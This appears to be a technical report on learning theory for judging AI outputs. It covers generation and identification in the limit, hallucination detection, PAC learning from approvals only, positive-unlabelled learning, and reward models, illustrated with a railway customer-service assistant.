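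Generators do better when judged by everything they produce over a whole run. The measure is the share of the first n members of K, listed in a fixed order, that the generator ever produces, as n grows. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that this share can be zero for Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm, while a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei guarantees at least half for every countable class. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the text may contain the other half, which the generator is not allowed to repeat.

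Kalavasis and colleagues point out that exact breadth is possible for every countable class when the learner has both approvals and rejections. The learner identifies K by enumeration and can then produce any of its members. With random data, the probability of failure falls exponentially. Rejections therefore help an assistant that should be able to give every acceptable answer, provided the rejections eventually cover the whole boundary of the set.

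### Avoiding a harmful set

An accurate answer can still be dangerous. A correct explanation of how to force open the doors of a moving train might belong to both a set K of accurate answers and a set H of harmful ones. Anastasopoulos and colleagues study a learner that sees every member of K with the label 1 and every member of H with the label 0, in any order. It must produce new members of K that are not in H. If there are only finitely many of these, or none, it must eventually output a special symbol meaning it has nothing safe to produce.

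They prove that no algorithm can identify the safe set for every pair of classes, and that generating from it is at least as hard as ordinary identification from approvals. To prove the first result, they let K contain all the integers. The adversary shows the even numbers from zero upwards as harmful and waits until the algorithm guesses that the safe set is all the other integers. It then reveals that −1 is harmful too, waits for the corrected guess, reveals −2, and so on. If the algorithm ever fails to correct its guess, the adversary reveals no more new harmful numbers and the algorithm stays wrong. If it corrects its guess every time, all the negative integers are harmful and it has been wrong infinitely often.

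In the proof by Anastasopoulos and colleagues, the learner fails because no label marks a number as safe. The label 1 means only that a number belongs to K, and the number may still turn out to be harmful. The learner therefore has to identify the safe set from rejections alone, which fails for some classes even when the rejections are complete. Anastasopoulos and colleagues mainly attribute the failure to incomplete rejections, since the harmful examples need not include every output outside the safe set. But the rejections in their proof are complete, because K contains every integer, so every unsafe integer belongs to H and eventually gets the label 0.

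The same shortage need not prevent the learner from producing safe outputs. When K contains everything and the safe set is always infinite, the method for generating from rejections alone still works. This can change if the generator must also fall silent when no safe output exists, as an example worked out for this report shows. Let K contain all positive integers, and suppose H contains either every number or, for some n, every number not divisible by 2ⁿ. The adversary first presents the odd numbers as harmful. The even numbers might all be safe, so the generator must eventually produce a number. The adversary then adds the numbers not divisible by 4, waits until the generator produces another number, adds those not divisible by 8, and continues in this way. Every number is eventually presented as harmful, so the generator should have fallen silent, but it keeps producing numbers.

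### Judging a model's whole range

Karbasi and colleagues study when one can detect that a language model produces unacceptable outputs, which they call hallucinations. Let G be the set of outputs the model can produce. A *detector* sees a text for K and can test whether any given output belongs to G or to any given candidate. After each approval, it declares whether G lies inside K. It succeeds if its verdict is always right from some point on. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed for a countable class if and only if a learner can identify that class from approvals.

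*From identification to detection.* After t approvals, the detector takes the learner's current guess L and checks the first t outputs in some fixed numbering of all outputs. If any of them belongs to G but not to L, the detector reports that G leaves the target. Otherwise it reports that G lies inside. Eventually L is always the target K. From then on, if G lies inside K, the detector finds no such output. If G does not, some output belongs to G but not to K, and the detector finds it once t reaches that output's number.

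Conversely, a learner can use a detector to identify K. After t approvals, it takes the candidates among the first t that contain every approved example. It runs a separate copy of the detector on each, treating that candidate as the model's output set G. Its guess for K is the first candidate that the detector classifies as lying inside the target.

Let L_z again be the first candidate equal to K. An approved example eventually rules out any earlier candidate that lacks a member of K. Any other earlier candidate contains all of K and more, so the detector eventually reports that it is not contained in K. The detector also eventually reports that L_z is contained in K. Only finitely many candidates come before L_z, so after some point the learner always names L_z. The detector rules out candidates that are too large, as rejections do in identification by enumeration.

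A variant of the earlier adversary argument, worked out here, shows the difficulty for Gold's class. Let G be the set of all numbers. The adversary again shows 1, then 2, then 3, but now moves to the next number each time the detector declares that G is not contained in the target. The detector must eventually declare this at each stage because the target may be finite. The complete stream is a text for the set of all numbers, so G is contained in the target, but the detector has denied this infinitely often.

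Karbasi and colleagues prove that, with an informant, detection is possible for every countable class. The detector checks whether each output labeled "unacceptable" belongs to G. It declares that G lies inside the target K until it finds one that does, and then declares that G extends outside K. If G lies inside K, no rejected output can belong to G, so the detector is right from the start. Otherwise, G contains an output outside K, and the informant eventually shows that output with its label.

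This detector never uses the approvals. It doesn't use the list of candidates either, so the proof works for any class. It needs rejections only of the unacceptable outputs that G can produce, because rejections of other outputs make no difference. The railway's staff could therefore do the detector's job by reading only the assistant's drafts. A single correct rejection of a draft proves that the assistant can produce something unacceptable. If they find nothing to reject, their conclusion that the assistant stays within the rules is always provisional.

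### When approvals settle the question

The advantage reverses if the company wants to know whether its assistant can give every acceptable answer, that is, whether G contains all of K. Approvals alone then suffice for every class, by the mirror image of Karbasi and colleagues' proof. The detector checks whether each approved output belongs to G. It reports that G covers K until an approved output falls outside G, and from then on it reports a gap. If there is a gap, the text eventually includes an output that falls in it.

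Deciding whether G covers K from rejections alone is as hard as the original question was from approvals. G covers K exactly when everything outside G is also outside K, so after swapping the labels, the question is again whether one set lies inside another, with rejections in place of approvals. By Karbasi and colleagues' theorem, a detector can answer it only for classes that a learner can identify from rejections alone.

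The table shows which classes make each task possible, among countable classes of infinite sets that each leave out at least one output. The entries for rejections alone follow from the arguments here.

| Task | Approvals alone | Rejections alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce new members of K | All | All | All |
| Be able to produce every member of K | Identifiable from approvals | Identifiable from rejections | All |
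| Decide whether G lies inside K | Identifiable from approvals | All | All |
| Decide whether G covers K | All | Identifiable from rejections | All |

Rejections are thus the natural evidence of what a model should not say, and approvals are the natural evidence of what it should be able to say. A detector generally needs both to establish that a model can produce every acceptable output and no others.

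### Judging one output at a time

Karbasi and colleagues conclude from their theorems that reliable detection requires human feedback with explicit rejections. This holds for judging a model's whole range of outputs, which means deciding whether one infinite set lies inside another. A reward model scores one output at a time and doesn't have to make that decision.

A judge that accepts exactly the outputs that have already been approved is eventually right about each single output, for every class, from approvals alone. Every output in K eventually appears in the text, and the judge accepts it from then on, while it never accepts an output outside K. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the judge becomes right about different outputs at different times. If K is infinite, the judge is still wrong about infinitely many of its members after any finite number of approvals.

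This judge is impractical because it rejects every acceptable answer that is new. But it shows that rejections give no advantage if the judge only has to become correct on each output eventually. Requiring the judge to be right about all outputs at once from some point on is too strong for most classes, because it would then accept exactly the outputs in K, and a learner could use them to identify K. A useful reward model has to meet a standard between these two. After a realistic amount of training, it should be right about most of the outputs it is given, including new ones.

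The same judge can detect hallucinations from approvals alone when G is finite. It declares that G lies inside K once someone has approved every member of G, and until then declares that it does not. Any model with a limit on answer length has a finite G, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to it. But this method is impractical when the number of possible answers has hundreds of digits, because nobody will ever approve them all.

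The positive theorem is just as remote from practice, because it doesn't specify how many rejections are needed before the detector can be trusted. If an assistant makes an unacceptable promise once in a million answers and the staff check a thousand random drafts, they will probably see nothing wrong. The detector will then indicate that the assistant stays within the rules, and the theorem guarantees only that this result will change if someone eventually rejects such a promise. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many rejections reliable detection requires.

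They also suggest the more practical question of whether the share of unacceptable outputs exceeds a chosen threshold. Most language models give every possible token a nonzero probability, so unless developers cut off the least likely ones, the model can in principle produce any string up to its length limit. G then almost certainly contains something unacceptable, and a detector that reports this gives the company no new information. The company needs to know how often the assistant produces unacceptable outputs, which it can estimate to a chosen accuracy from a random sample of correctly labeled drafts, without identifying K or waiting for the limit.

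## Learning from a finite sample of approvals

Developers would like to know in advance how many examples they need. Theorems about learning in the limit don't provide that number, but PAC learning can, if developers accept a small share of wrong judgments. A learner given both approvals and rejections can meet this standard for a very broad range of classes, but a learner given only approvals fails on some of the simplest, including the class of rules that each reject exactly one output.

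### The standard with both labels

Leslie Valiant introduced PAC learning in 1984. The learner sees n outputs drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, each correctly labeled as inside or outside a target set K, and returns a set h. Its error is the probability that a fresh output from D belongs to exactly one of h and K. A class is PAC learnable if, for every error bound ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size at which the learner's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same sample size must work for every target in the class and every D.

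The *VC dimension* determines which classes qualify. A class *shatters* a group of points if, for every way of labeling them acceptable or unacceptable, some candidate produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group the class shatters. Intervals on a line can produce all four labelings of any two points, but they cannot shatter three points because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Their VC dimension is therefore 2. If a class shatters groups of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

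With both labels, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. Any rule that returns a candidate consistent with all the labels then learns the class, and it needs at most a constant times (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples.

### Sampling from one side and counting errors on both

In the positive-only version, the learner receives n independent draws from the acceptable part of D, but its error is measured under the whole of D. Accepting an unacceptable output therefore counts as an error, although the learner never sees one. Valiant gave a reason to study one-sided data when he remarked that one can reasonably discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but might prefer not to do so for everything that is not an elephant.

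When approvals are sampled at random, the learner can sometimes infer something from the kinds of answer that are missing, which it can't do with a text. If one in ten of the railway's acceptable answers promised a refund, the chance that a thousand random approvals would include no such promise is below 1 in 10⁴⁵. The learner can conclude that acceptable refund promises are rare or do not exist, so it loses little by rejecting all refund promises. But it learns nothing about how common unacceptable ones are, and they could make up half of the assistant's drafts.

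This suggests a cautious strategy called the *closure rule*, which accepts only the outputs common to every candidate that fits the approvals. These outputs form the closure of the approvals. They are always safe to accept, so the rule errs only by rejecting acceptable outputs.

Suppose that outputs are numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the candidates are intervals, and the target runs from 0.2 to 0.6. The closure of n approvals is the interval from the smallest to the largest. On average, n random points in an interval of length 0.4 leave a gap of 0.4/(n + 1) at each end, so the expected error is

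2 × 0.4/(n + 1) = 0.8/(n + 1),

which is 0.02 for 39 approvals.

Rejections would not help much here, according to a calculation made for this report. The calculation uses 39 random outputs from the whole range, each labelled as approved or rejected, and places each end of the interval halfway between the nearest approval and the nearest rejection. The expected error is about 0.025, slightly worse than with 39 approvals, because only about 16 of the 39 outputs fall inside the target. The closure rule would have an error of about 0.05 on the same outputs, so rejections halve the error in this comparison, but a few more approvals would do the same.

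The closure rule also works for intervals under any other distribution. It leaves out more than a share ε of the acceptable outputs only if no approval falls in the outermost ε/2 at one end. With n approvals, the probability of this is at most 2e^(−εn/2). For an error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, 738 approvals are enough.

### When the closure rule succeeds

In 1989, Geréb-Graus determined which classes can be learned from approvals when the learner may return any set. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition: a class is learnable in this setting if and only if the collection of all finite intersections of its candidates has finite VC dimension. When it does, the closure rule learns the class.

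Intersecting two intervals gives another interval or nothing, so the larger class is no richer than the original. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) lists other classes in which the closure is always a candidate, including boxes with sides parallel to the axes and k-CNF formulas. A k-CNF formula is like a checklist in which each item requires at least one of up to k properties. One item for the railway might be "promises no money, or cites the refund policy". The closure rule keeps every possible item that all the approved answers satisfy.

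If each checklist item mentions at most two of 20 yes-or-no properties, there are at most 820 possible items and so at most 2⁸²⁰ checklists. By a standard counting argument, about 57,000 approvals are enough for an error of at most 1% with probability at least 95%, whatever the distribution. This guarantee holds only if one of those checklists describes what the staff accept.

### Everything is allowed except one output

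Now suppose there are N possible outputs and each candidate leaves out exactly one of them. The VC dimension is 1, because no candidate rejects two outputs. This class is easy to learn from both labels, since a single rejection identifies the target. If the forbidden output has probability ½, the chance that ten labeled draws all miss it is 1 in 1,024.

With approvals alone, the learner fails. Keep probability ½ on the forbidden output and spread the rest evenly over the N − 1 acceptable ones. After n approvals, the forbidden output could be any of those not yet approved, and the learner has no way to tell them apart. If it accepts them all, it accepts the forbidden one and has an error of ½. If it rejects them all, as the closure rule does, it gets the forbidden output right but rejects almost everything acceptable, which costs nearly as much. Rejecting only some of them is no better. Averaged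 over the N possible targets, the error of any learner is at least

½ · (1 − n/(N − 1)),

by a calculation worked out here. With a thousand approvals and a million acceptable outputs, this is 0.4995, while a learner that accepts everything without looking at any data has an error of 0.5. For any fixed number of approvals, the bound approaches ½ as N grows. If the set of possible outputs is infinite, no sample size works for every distribution.

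The failure depends on the forbidden output being common. If it had probability 1 in 1,000, accepting everything would be wrong only about once in 1,000 outputs. But the approvals would look the same whether the forbidden output was common or rare, so the learner can't know whether accepting everything is safe. Knowing that acceptable outputs are reasonably common, as they are in this example, would not help. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) prove in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* that learning remains impossible in the worst case even when the learner knows a lower bound on the share of acceptable outputs.

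The same class is identifiable in the limit from text, even when the outputs are all the positive integers. The learner guesses that the forbidden number is the smallest one not yet approved. If the forbidden number is 7, the numbers from 1 to 6 all appear eventually, and the learner is right from then on. This works because a text includes every acceptable output at some point, and because there is no limit on how many examples the learner can see before it settles on the right answer. In PAC learning, by contrast, a random sample may never include an acceptable output that has little or no probability, and the developer must fix the sample size without knowing the target.

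*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) uses nearly the same class on strings of d bits, but adds the set of all strings. The VC dimension is still 1, but the intersections of sets in the class include every subset of the 2^d strings. On an infinite set of outputs, adding the set of all outputs would also make the class unidentifiable from text, because that set would have no tell-tale set.

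### Why half-planes fail

Every failure of approvals in this setting comes from the one-forbidden-output problem. The argument for this was worked out for this report. Suppose the finite intersections of a class shatter a group of m points. Then for each point x in the group, some intersection contains the other m − 1 points and leaves out x. Every candidate used to form that intersection contains the other m − 1 points, and at least one of them leaves out x. Restricted to these m points, the original class therefore includes every set that leaves out exactly one point. Conversely, if a class includes all those sets for some m points, intersecting them produces every smaller subset, so the intersections shatter the group.

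A class is thus unlearnable from approvals exactly when it contains the one-forbidden-output problem for groups of every size. According to Ben-David and colleagues, Hanneke used a closely related number, the one-centered star number, to determine how many approvals a learner needs to learn the learnable classes.

This rules out a class that developers might well want to use. Suppose two measured features describe each answer, and an answer is acceptable when a weighted sum of them exceeds a threshold. The candidate rules are half-planes, which have VC dimension 3, so a learner given both approvals and rejections can learn them. But for any number of points on a circle, a straight line can separate any one from all the others, so no fixed number of approvals is enough for every distribution. Lee and colleagues describe the classical results as largely negative because almost no interesting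 class is learnable from approvals in the worst case.

If an answer were instead acceptable when each feature fell within its own range, the candidate sets would be boxes, and the closure rule would learn them. So the same two features can define a learnable or an unlearnable class, depending on how they are combined.

### Learners that must name a candidate

The closure may not be in the hypothesis class. A *proper* learner must return a member of that class, while an *improper* one may return any set. This distinction affects which classes are learnable from approvals alone, but not which are learnable from both approvals and rejections.

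Ben-David and colleagues show this with three outputs, which could be a timetable answer, a promise of a voucher and a promise of cash. The timetable answer is always acceptable, and so is exactly one of the two promises. Suppose that half of all drafts are timetable answers and the other half are the unacceptable promise, so that every approval is a timetable answer. An improper learner can avoid all error by accepting only timetable answers. A proper learner must also accept one of the promises, with no evidence about which is acceptable, so for at least one of the two targets it has an error of ½ at least half the time, however many approvals it sees. A text would give the learner that evidence, because it would eventually include the acceptable promise, however rare.

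In 1987 Balas Natarajan studied proper learners that must never accept an unacceptable output. Such a learner exists exactly when the VC dimension is finite and the closure of every sample of approvals is a candidate. Natarajan conjectured that the same condition would apply to proper learners that may wrongly accept outputs as well as wrongly reject them.

Ben-David and colleagues refute this with the class that contains {1}, {2}, and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. If the approvals include both 1 and 2 and nothing else, the target must be {1, 2, i} for some unknown i. The closure is {1, 2}, which is not a candidate, so the conjecture implies that no proper learner exists. But a learner can pick a value for i at random from a long list. If the list has M entries, the chance of wrongly accepting any given unacceptable output is at most 1/M, so the expected probability of false acceptances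 is also at most 1/M. With 8,000 entries, the learner falsely accepts more than 0.5% of outputs at most 2.5% of the time. If the target's i has a substantial probability, it will appear among the approvals and the learner will not have to guess.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that a class is properly learnable from approvals if and only if it has finite VC dimension and satisfies a general condition called *uniform exterior separability*. This condition requires that for every tolerance η there is a list length M(η) that works for every finite, nonempty set of approvals the class allows. For each such set, there must be a list of M(η) candidates, possibly with repeats, that all contain the approvals. No output outside the closure may belong to more than a share η of the list.

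The condition is enough because the learner can pick a candidate at random from the list. The VC dimension is finite, so with enough approvals, every candidate that contains them all is likely to miss only a small share of the acceptable outputs. Every unacceptable output lies outside the closure, so the learner accepts it with probability at most η.

To see why it is necessary, take any set S of approvals and any output x outside its closure. Let the target be a candidate that contains S but not x, and put half the probability on x and spread the other half evenly over S. The learner sees only approvals, so the distribution of its sample is the same whichever x we chose, and a successful learner must rarely accept each such x. Its possible answers then give a distribution over candidates with the required property, and finite VC dimension lets us replace that distribution with a list of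 bounded length.

The one-forbidden-output class fails the condition badly. The closure of a sample contains only the approved outputs, but every candidate accepts all but one of the remaining outputs. The three-output example also fails. Each candidate accepts one promise, so in any list of candidates, at least half must accept the same promise.

### Why randomness helps

A learner that follows a fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same sample, so there may be a distribution that puts half its probability on the output that the rule wrongly accepts. Random choice protects the learner because the distribution is set before the learner chooses.

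Suppose the candidates are all the pairs {1, a} with a at least 2, and the approvals only repeat 1. For a given sample size, a fixed rule that accepts 1 must always return the same pair, say {1, 5}. If the target is {1, 6} and the output 5 has probability ½, the error is ½ every time. Choosing the value of a at random from a long list avoids this, as before. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a learner needs few random bits, with the number growing roughly in proportion to the VC dimension plus the logarithm of 1/(εδ). For the list of 8,000, 13 coin flips would be enough.

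Sometimes the sample supplies the randomness. In the class that refutes Natarajan's conjecture, a learner without coin flips can set i to the number of times 1 appears among the approvals. This number varies from sample to sample if 1 and 2 are both common. If one of them is rare, the learner returns {1} or {2}, leaving out an output it has seen approved. Ben-David and colleagues prove that no learner without randomness can succeed on this class if it always accepts everything in its sample. With both labels, however, agreeing with the whole sample works reliably for every learnable class.

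Finite VC dimension also guarantees less with approvals alone. Suppose each candidate contains 1, 2 and every number from some threshold upwards. If the approvals contain only 1 and 2, a proper learner must still choose a threshold, and however it chooses, there is some number so large that it will almost certainly accept it. That number may be both unacceptable and common. The learner can do well if the sample size may depend on the target. After n approvals that are all 1 or 2, it chooses n as the threshold, which is safe once n has passed the true one. This resembles identification in the limit. Ben-David and colleagues show that for another class of VC dimension 1, a proper learner fails even if the sample size may depend on the target.

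| Hypothesis class | Both labels | Approvals, any answer allowed | Approvals, answer must be a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals on a line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {1}, {2} and every {1, 2, i} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every pair {1, a} | Yes | Yes | Only with randomness |
| 1, 2 and all numbers from a upwards | Yes | Yes | No |
| The timetable answer and one of two promises | Yes | Yes | No |
| Half-planes | Yes | No | No |
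| All numbers except one | Yes | No | No |

### A question that the axioms do not settle

With both approvals and rejections, every class of finite VC dimension has a proper learner that uses no randomness. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, construct a class for which the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), if consistent, neither prove nor refute that such a learner exists when only approvals are available.

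The outputs in this class are the members of an infinite set A and an infinite list of markers b₁, b₂, b₃, … Each candidate is either a single output or all of A plus one marker. The VC dimension is 2. If the approvals are several different members of A, a proper learner must choose between a single output, which misses most of A, and all of A plus a marker that may be unacceptable. A randomized learner can pick the marker at random, but a deterministic learner has to make the marker vary with the sample, and whether it can do so depends on the size of A.

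If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, the learner can choose a marker by first assigning a different real number to each member of A. It then finds the first rational number on a fixed list that leaves a reasonable number of approvals on each side, and counts the approvals below it. The rational number and the count together determine the marker. Because the count varies at random, no marker comes up often.

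If A is vastly larger, no rule works. The proof uses a theorem of Erdős and Rado, which the language model GPT-6-Pro suggested, to show that for any rule, A has an infinite part on which the rule treats all samples without repeats the same way. On these samples, the rule either always returns a single output or always chooses the same marker. The rule therefore fails on a distribution that draws its approvals from that part and, in the second case, puts half its probability on that marker.

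The undecided case concerns a set of size ℵ_ω, the smallest infinite size above ℵ₀ (the size of the set of whole numbers), ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. If the real numbers outnumber this set, which the axioms allow, the learner exists. The axioms also allow the set to be so much larger than the real numbers that no learner exists. Any lower bound on the VC dimension can be demonstrated with finitely many outputs and candidates. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that no quantity with this property determines which classes are learnable without randomness.

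When the set of outputs is smaller than ℵ_ω, a proper learner without randomness exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension, the class has uniform exterior separability, and the closure of each single approved output is a candidate. This covers every countable set of outputs, including the set of all finite strings of text, so the independence result does not limit what can be learned about a language model's answers. The independence result also concerns whether any rule exists, including rules that no computer could run.

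Learning without randomness may still require many more examples. The number guaranteed to be enough grows with 1/(εδ)³, which is 8 billion for an error (ε) of 1% and a failure probability (δ) of 5%, before constant factors. With randomness, it grows only slightly faster than 1/ε. The guarantee without randomness is an upper bound, and the number actually needed is unknown.

### What matters for a trained model

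The distinctions between proper and improper learners, and between random and fixed rules, probably matter little for a reward model. The set it learns does not have to come from a prescribed list, and its training usually involves random choices.

A much more important problem is that agreeing with the data isn't enough. A reward model trained only to give approved answers high scores can fit them perfectly by giving every answer a high score. Rejections would rule out this solution, but with approvals alone, developers need another way to limit high scores to a smaller set of answers. Supervised fine-tuning has such a limit built in because probabilities must add up to one, but a reward model's scores have no fixed total.

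The result on half-planes is also relevant, because a reward model with fixed features, a linear final layer and a threshold accepts exactly the answers on one side of a linear boundary. However, the theorem is about the worst-case distribution, and learning can still be possible with unlabelled outputs or a suitably smooth distribution.

PAC guarantees also assume that the model will judge outputs from the same distribution as its training sample. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption by making high-scoring answers more common. If the reward model wrongly accepts an answer that appeared once in a million original drafts, that answer may become one of the assistant's most frequent replies. The closure rule accepts no unacceptable output under any distribution, provided that the target is in the hypothesis class. A learner guaranteed only to classify 99% of the original drafts correctly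 lacks this protection, even if it was trained on both approved and rejected examples.

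## What can stand in for rejections

In the worst case, no fixed number of approvals is enough to learn a half-plane or to find the one forbidden output among a million. But developers without rejections usually have other information. They can have the assistant write unlimited unlabelled drafts, and they may have a rough sample of the answers customers will see or know how staff chose which answers to approve. Each can replace rejections, but only under an assumption about where the approvals came from.

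### Choosing the smallest set that fits

Unlabelled outputs drawn from the whole distribution D can stand in for rejections. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2002), in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents*, studied a rule that uses them. Among the candidates that contain every approval, the learner chooses the one that contains the fewest unlabelled outputs. If the target belongs to a class of VC dimension d, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the approved and unlabelled samples each have a constant times (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε members. This is the same formula as for learning from both labels, so half-planes become learnable.

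The rule relies on a short identity. Let a be the share of outputs that a candidate accepts, α the share that are acceptable, and m the share that are acceptable but that the candidate rejects. The candidate correctly accepts a share α − m, so it wrongly accepts a − α + m, and its total error is

a − α + 2m.

The approvals keep m small, because a candidate that contains a large random sample of the acceptable outputs is unlikely to miss many others. The learner can estimate a from the unlabelled outputs. It does not need to know α, because α is the same for every candidate and so does not affect which one is best.

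In the class where one of a million outputs is forbidden, and that output has probability ½, a thousand approvals barely helped the learner. But in a sample of ten unlabelled outputs, the forbidden one appears at least twice about 99% of the time, while an acceptable one almost never repeats. The rule then excludes the repeated output, because nobody has approved it and excluding it removes more of the sample than excluding any other output would.

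Lee and colleagues describe a cruder method, which counts every unlabelled output as a rejection and looks for the candidate that contradicts the fewest labels. This can still find the target if each acceptable output appears more often as an approval than as a supposed rejection. By this report's own calculation, that requires fewer than 1/α unlabelled outputs per approval, where α is the share of outputs that are acceptable. If 30% of drafts are acceptable, three unlabelled drafts per approval are few enough. With four, rejecting everything contradicts fewer labels than the target does.

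### How much data the rule needs

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) prove in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* that collecting more unlabelled outputs can't greatly reduce the number of approvals a learner needs. For a class of VC dimension d ≥ 2, the learner needs at least a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε approvals, however many unlabelled outputs it has.

The minimum number of unlabelled outputs depends on the *claw number* of the class. This is the largest h such that, for every n ≥ h, there is a group of n points where, for any h of them, some candidate in the class leaves out exactly those h. The class that forbids one output has claw number 1. When h is at least 1, the learner needs at least a constant times (h + ln(1/δ))/ε unlabelled outputs, however many approvals it has. Mansouri and Ben-David also show that the claw number is zero exactly when the finite intersections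 of the candidates have finite VC dimension. This is also the condition for the closure rule to work, so the learner needs unlabelled outputs for exactly those classes it cannot learn from approvals alone.

All these results assume that the approvals are a random sample of the acceptable outputs in D. If the staff approve some kinds of acceptable answer less readily than others, the rule still works but needs more approvals. Suppose acceptable promises of a refund make up 10% of the acceptable drafts but only 1% of the approvals. The learner then needs roughly ten times as many approvals to reach the same confidence about refunds.

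Learning is much harder if the approvals can include outputs that the assistant would never write, for example when staff write the approved answers themselves. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that for some classes of VC dimension 1, the number of examples must then grow with the square root of the number of possible outputs. To avoid this, they have to add assumptions, including a clear gap between acceptable and unacceptable outputs.

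### Asking about particular outputs

A learner can do better if it can choose which outputs to ask about. In *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026) study a learner that can ask about any output. It gets a reply with probability ω if the output is acceptable and never gets one if it is unacceptable. This is much like feedback from customers who either click "this helped" or do nothing.

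The learner can draw conclusions from silence about many outputs, even though silence about a single output is ambiguous here. It asks about outputs on which its remaining candidates disagree. If it gets few replies, most of those outputs are probably unacceptable, so it discards the candidates that accept the most. For classes in which the region of disagreement shrinks steadily as the candidates get closer to the target, the number of questions grows at most as a power of ln(1/ε). Collecting enough random approvals would take a number of questions proportional to 1/ε.

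This inference depends on ω being the same for every acceptable output. If customers rarely thank an assistant for a correct refusal, the learner will classify correct refusals as unacceptable. The proof also requires that no output have positive probability, because asking again about the same output gives no new information. An assistant that sends the same reply to a third of its customers would violate this condition, and Mansouri and colleagues leave that case open.

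### Four answers and a missing factor

People don't always agree on whether an answer is acceptable. Suppose a customer asks for a refund after a cancelled train, and the railway's assistant drafts one of four answers, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The staff approve the first answer 90% of the time, the second 60%, the third 30% and the last never. Overall, they approve 36% + 18% + 6% = 60% of the drafts.

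| Answer | Share of drafts | Share of approvals | Approvals ÷ drafts | True approval rate | Rate if the first answer were always approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the refund form | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Refers to the ticket office | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Offers a voucher | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Promises £40 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Developers who have only the drafts and a sample of the approvals can work out the fourth column. By Bayes' rule, the approval rate of each answer is the ratio in that column multiplied by c, the share of all drafts that the staff approve. The true value of c is 0.6, but the developers know only that it is at most 1/1.5, or 2/3, because no approval rate can exceed 1. Every smaller positive value fits the data equally well. The developers can therefore rank the four answers correctly, but they can't tell whether the staff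 approve the ticket-office answer two times in three or one time in twenty.

Labels on randomly chosen drafts supply the missing factor. If the staff mark 100 drafts and approve about 60, the developers know c to within about 0.1. A random sample of rejected drafts would also do, even if nobody recorded how many drafts the staff had read. The link to the refund form makes up 40% of the drafts, 60% of the approvals and 10% of the rejections, so

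0.4 = 0.6c + 0.1(1 − c),

which gives c = 0.6. Even one rejection of that answer shows that c is below 2/3, which no number of approvals could show.

Mansouri and Ben-David prove that this is a general obstacle. Suppose every draft is the same answer, and people approve it either 70% or 30% of the time. The learner sees the same approved examples and the same drafts in both cases. Whether it approves or rejects the answer, in one of the two cases it disagrees with people 70% of the time, while the opposite verdict would disagree only 30% of the time. For any class with at least two candidates, a learner that does not know the overall approval rate α cannot guarantee an error below max(α, 1 − α)/min(α, 1 − α) times that of the best candidate. If it knows α, it can learn every class of finite VC dimension, but the number of examples it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

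Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proposed a popular way to estimate a missing factor of this kind. Suppose the staff read the drafts but record only some of their approvals. The developers train a classifier to predict which drafts have a recorded approval. The ideal prediction for each draft is the chance that the staff approve it times the chance e that they record an approval. If the staff would give the same verdict every time they read a given draft, the ideal prediction for an approved draft is e, so the developers can estimate e by averaging the classifier's predictions over the drafts with recorded approvals.

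In the four-answer example, this estimate is wrong. If the staff record half of their approvals, the ideal predictions are 0.45, 0.3, 0.15 and 0. Their average over the recorded approvals is 0.375, not 0.5. Dividing by 0.375 gives approval rates of 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The first is impossible, and the next two are too high. The method works when the target set is clear-cut but overstates approval when people disagree.

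### Treating a model's own samples as rejections

Developers who train a reward model from approvals alone can treat the outputs of the model it rewards as rejections. Robotics researchers have tried this in *generative adversarial imitation learning*, where a classifier learns to tell an expert's demonstrations from a robot's own behaviour, and the robot is rewarded for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. The demonstrations serve as approvals, and everything the robot does as a rejection.

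Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, explain why labeling all of the robot's own attempts as failures stops working. At first the robot moves at random and nearly always fails, so the labels are mostly right. As it improves, more of its attempts succeed, but the classifier is still trained to give them low scores. To keep telling these attempts apart from the approved examples, the classifier may use irrelevant features such as the lighting in the images, and the robot then gets a low reward whatever it does.

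The four answers show another kind of damage, by a calculation worked out here. Train a classifier on equal numbers of approvals, with shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and of the assistant's own drafts, all marked as rejections. The ideal classifier gives each answer the score

share of approvals / (share of approvals + share of drafts).

With the original drafts, the scores are 0.6, 0.5, 0.33 and 0, which rank the answers correctly. If training then moves the assistant's shares to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, matching those of the approvals, the first three answers all score 0.5, although the staff approve one of them 90% of the time and another 30%. If the assistant improves further and links to the refund form 80% of the time, refers to the ticket office 15% and offers a voucher 5%, the best answer scores 0.43 and the other two score 0.67. The classifier now rewards the assistant for giving worse answers,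 because the best one appears so often among the supposed rejections.

Xu and Denil's remedy is to treat the robot's behaviour as unlabelled. If a share η of it is successful, they can write the loss without any rejections, as

η · E_approved[ℓ₊] + E_unlabelled[ℓ₋] − η · E_approved[ℓ₋],

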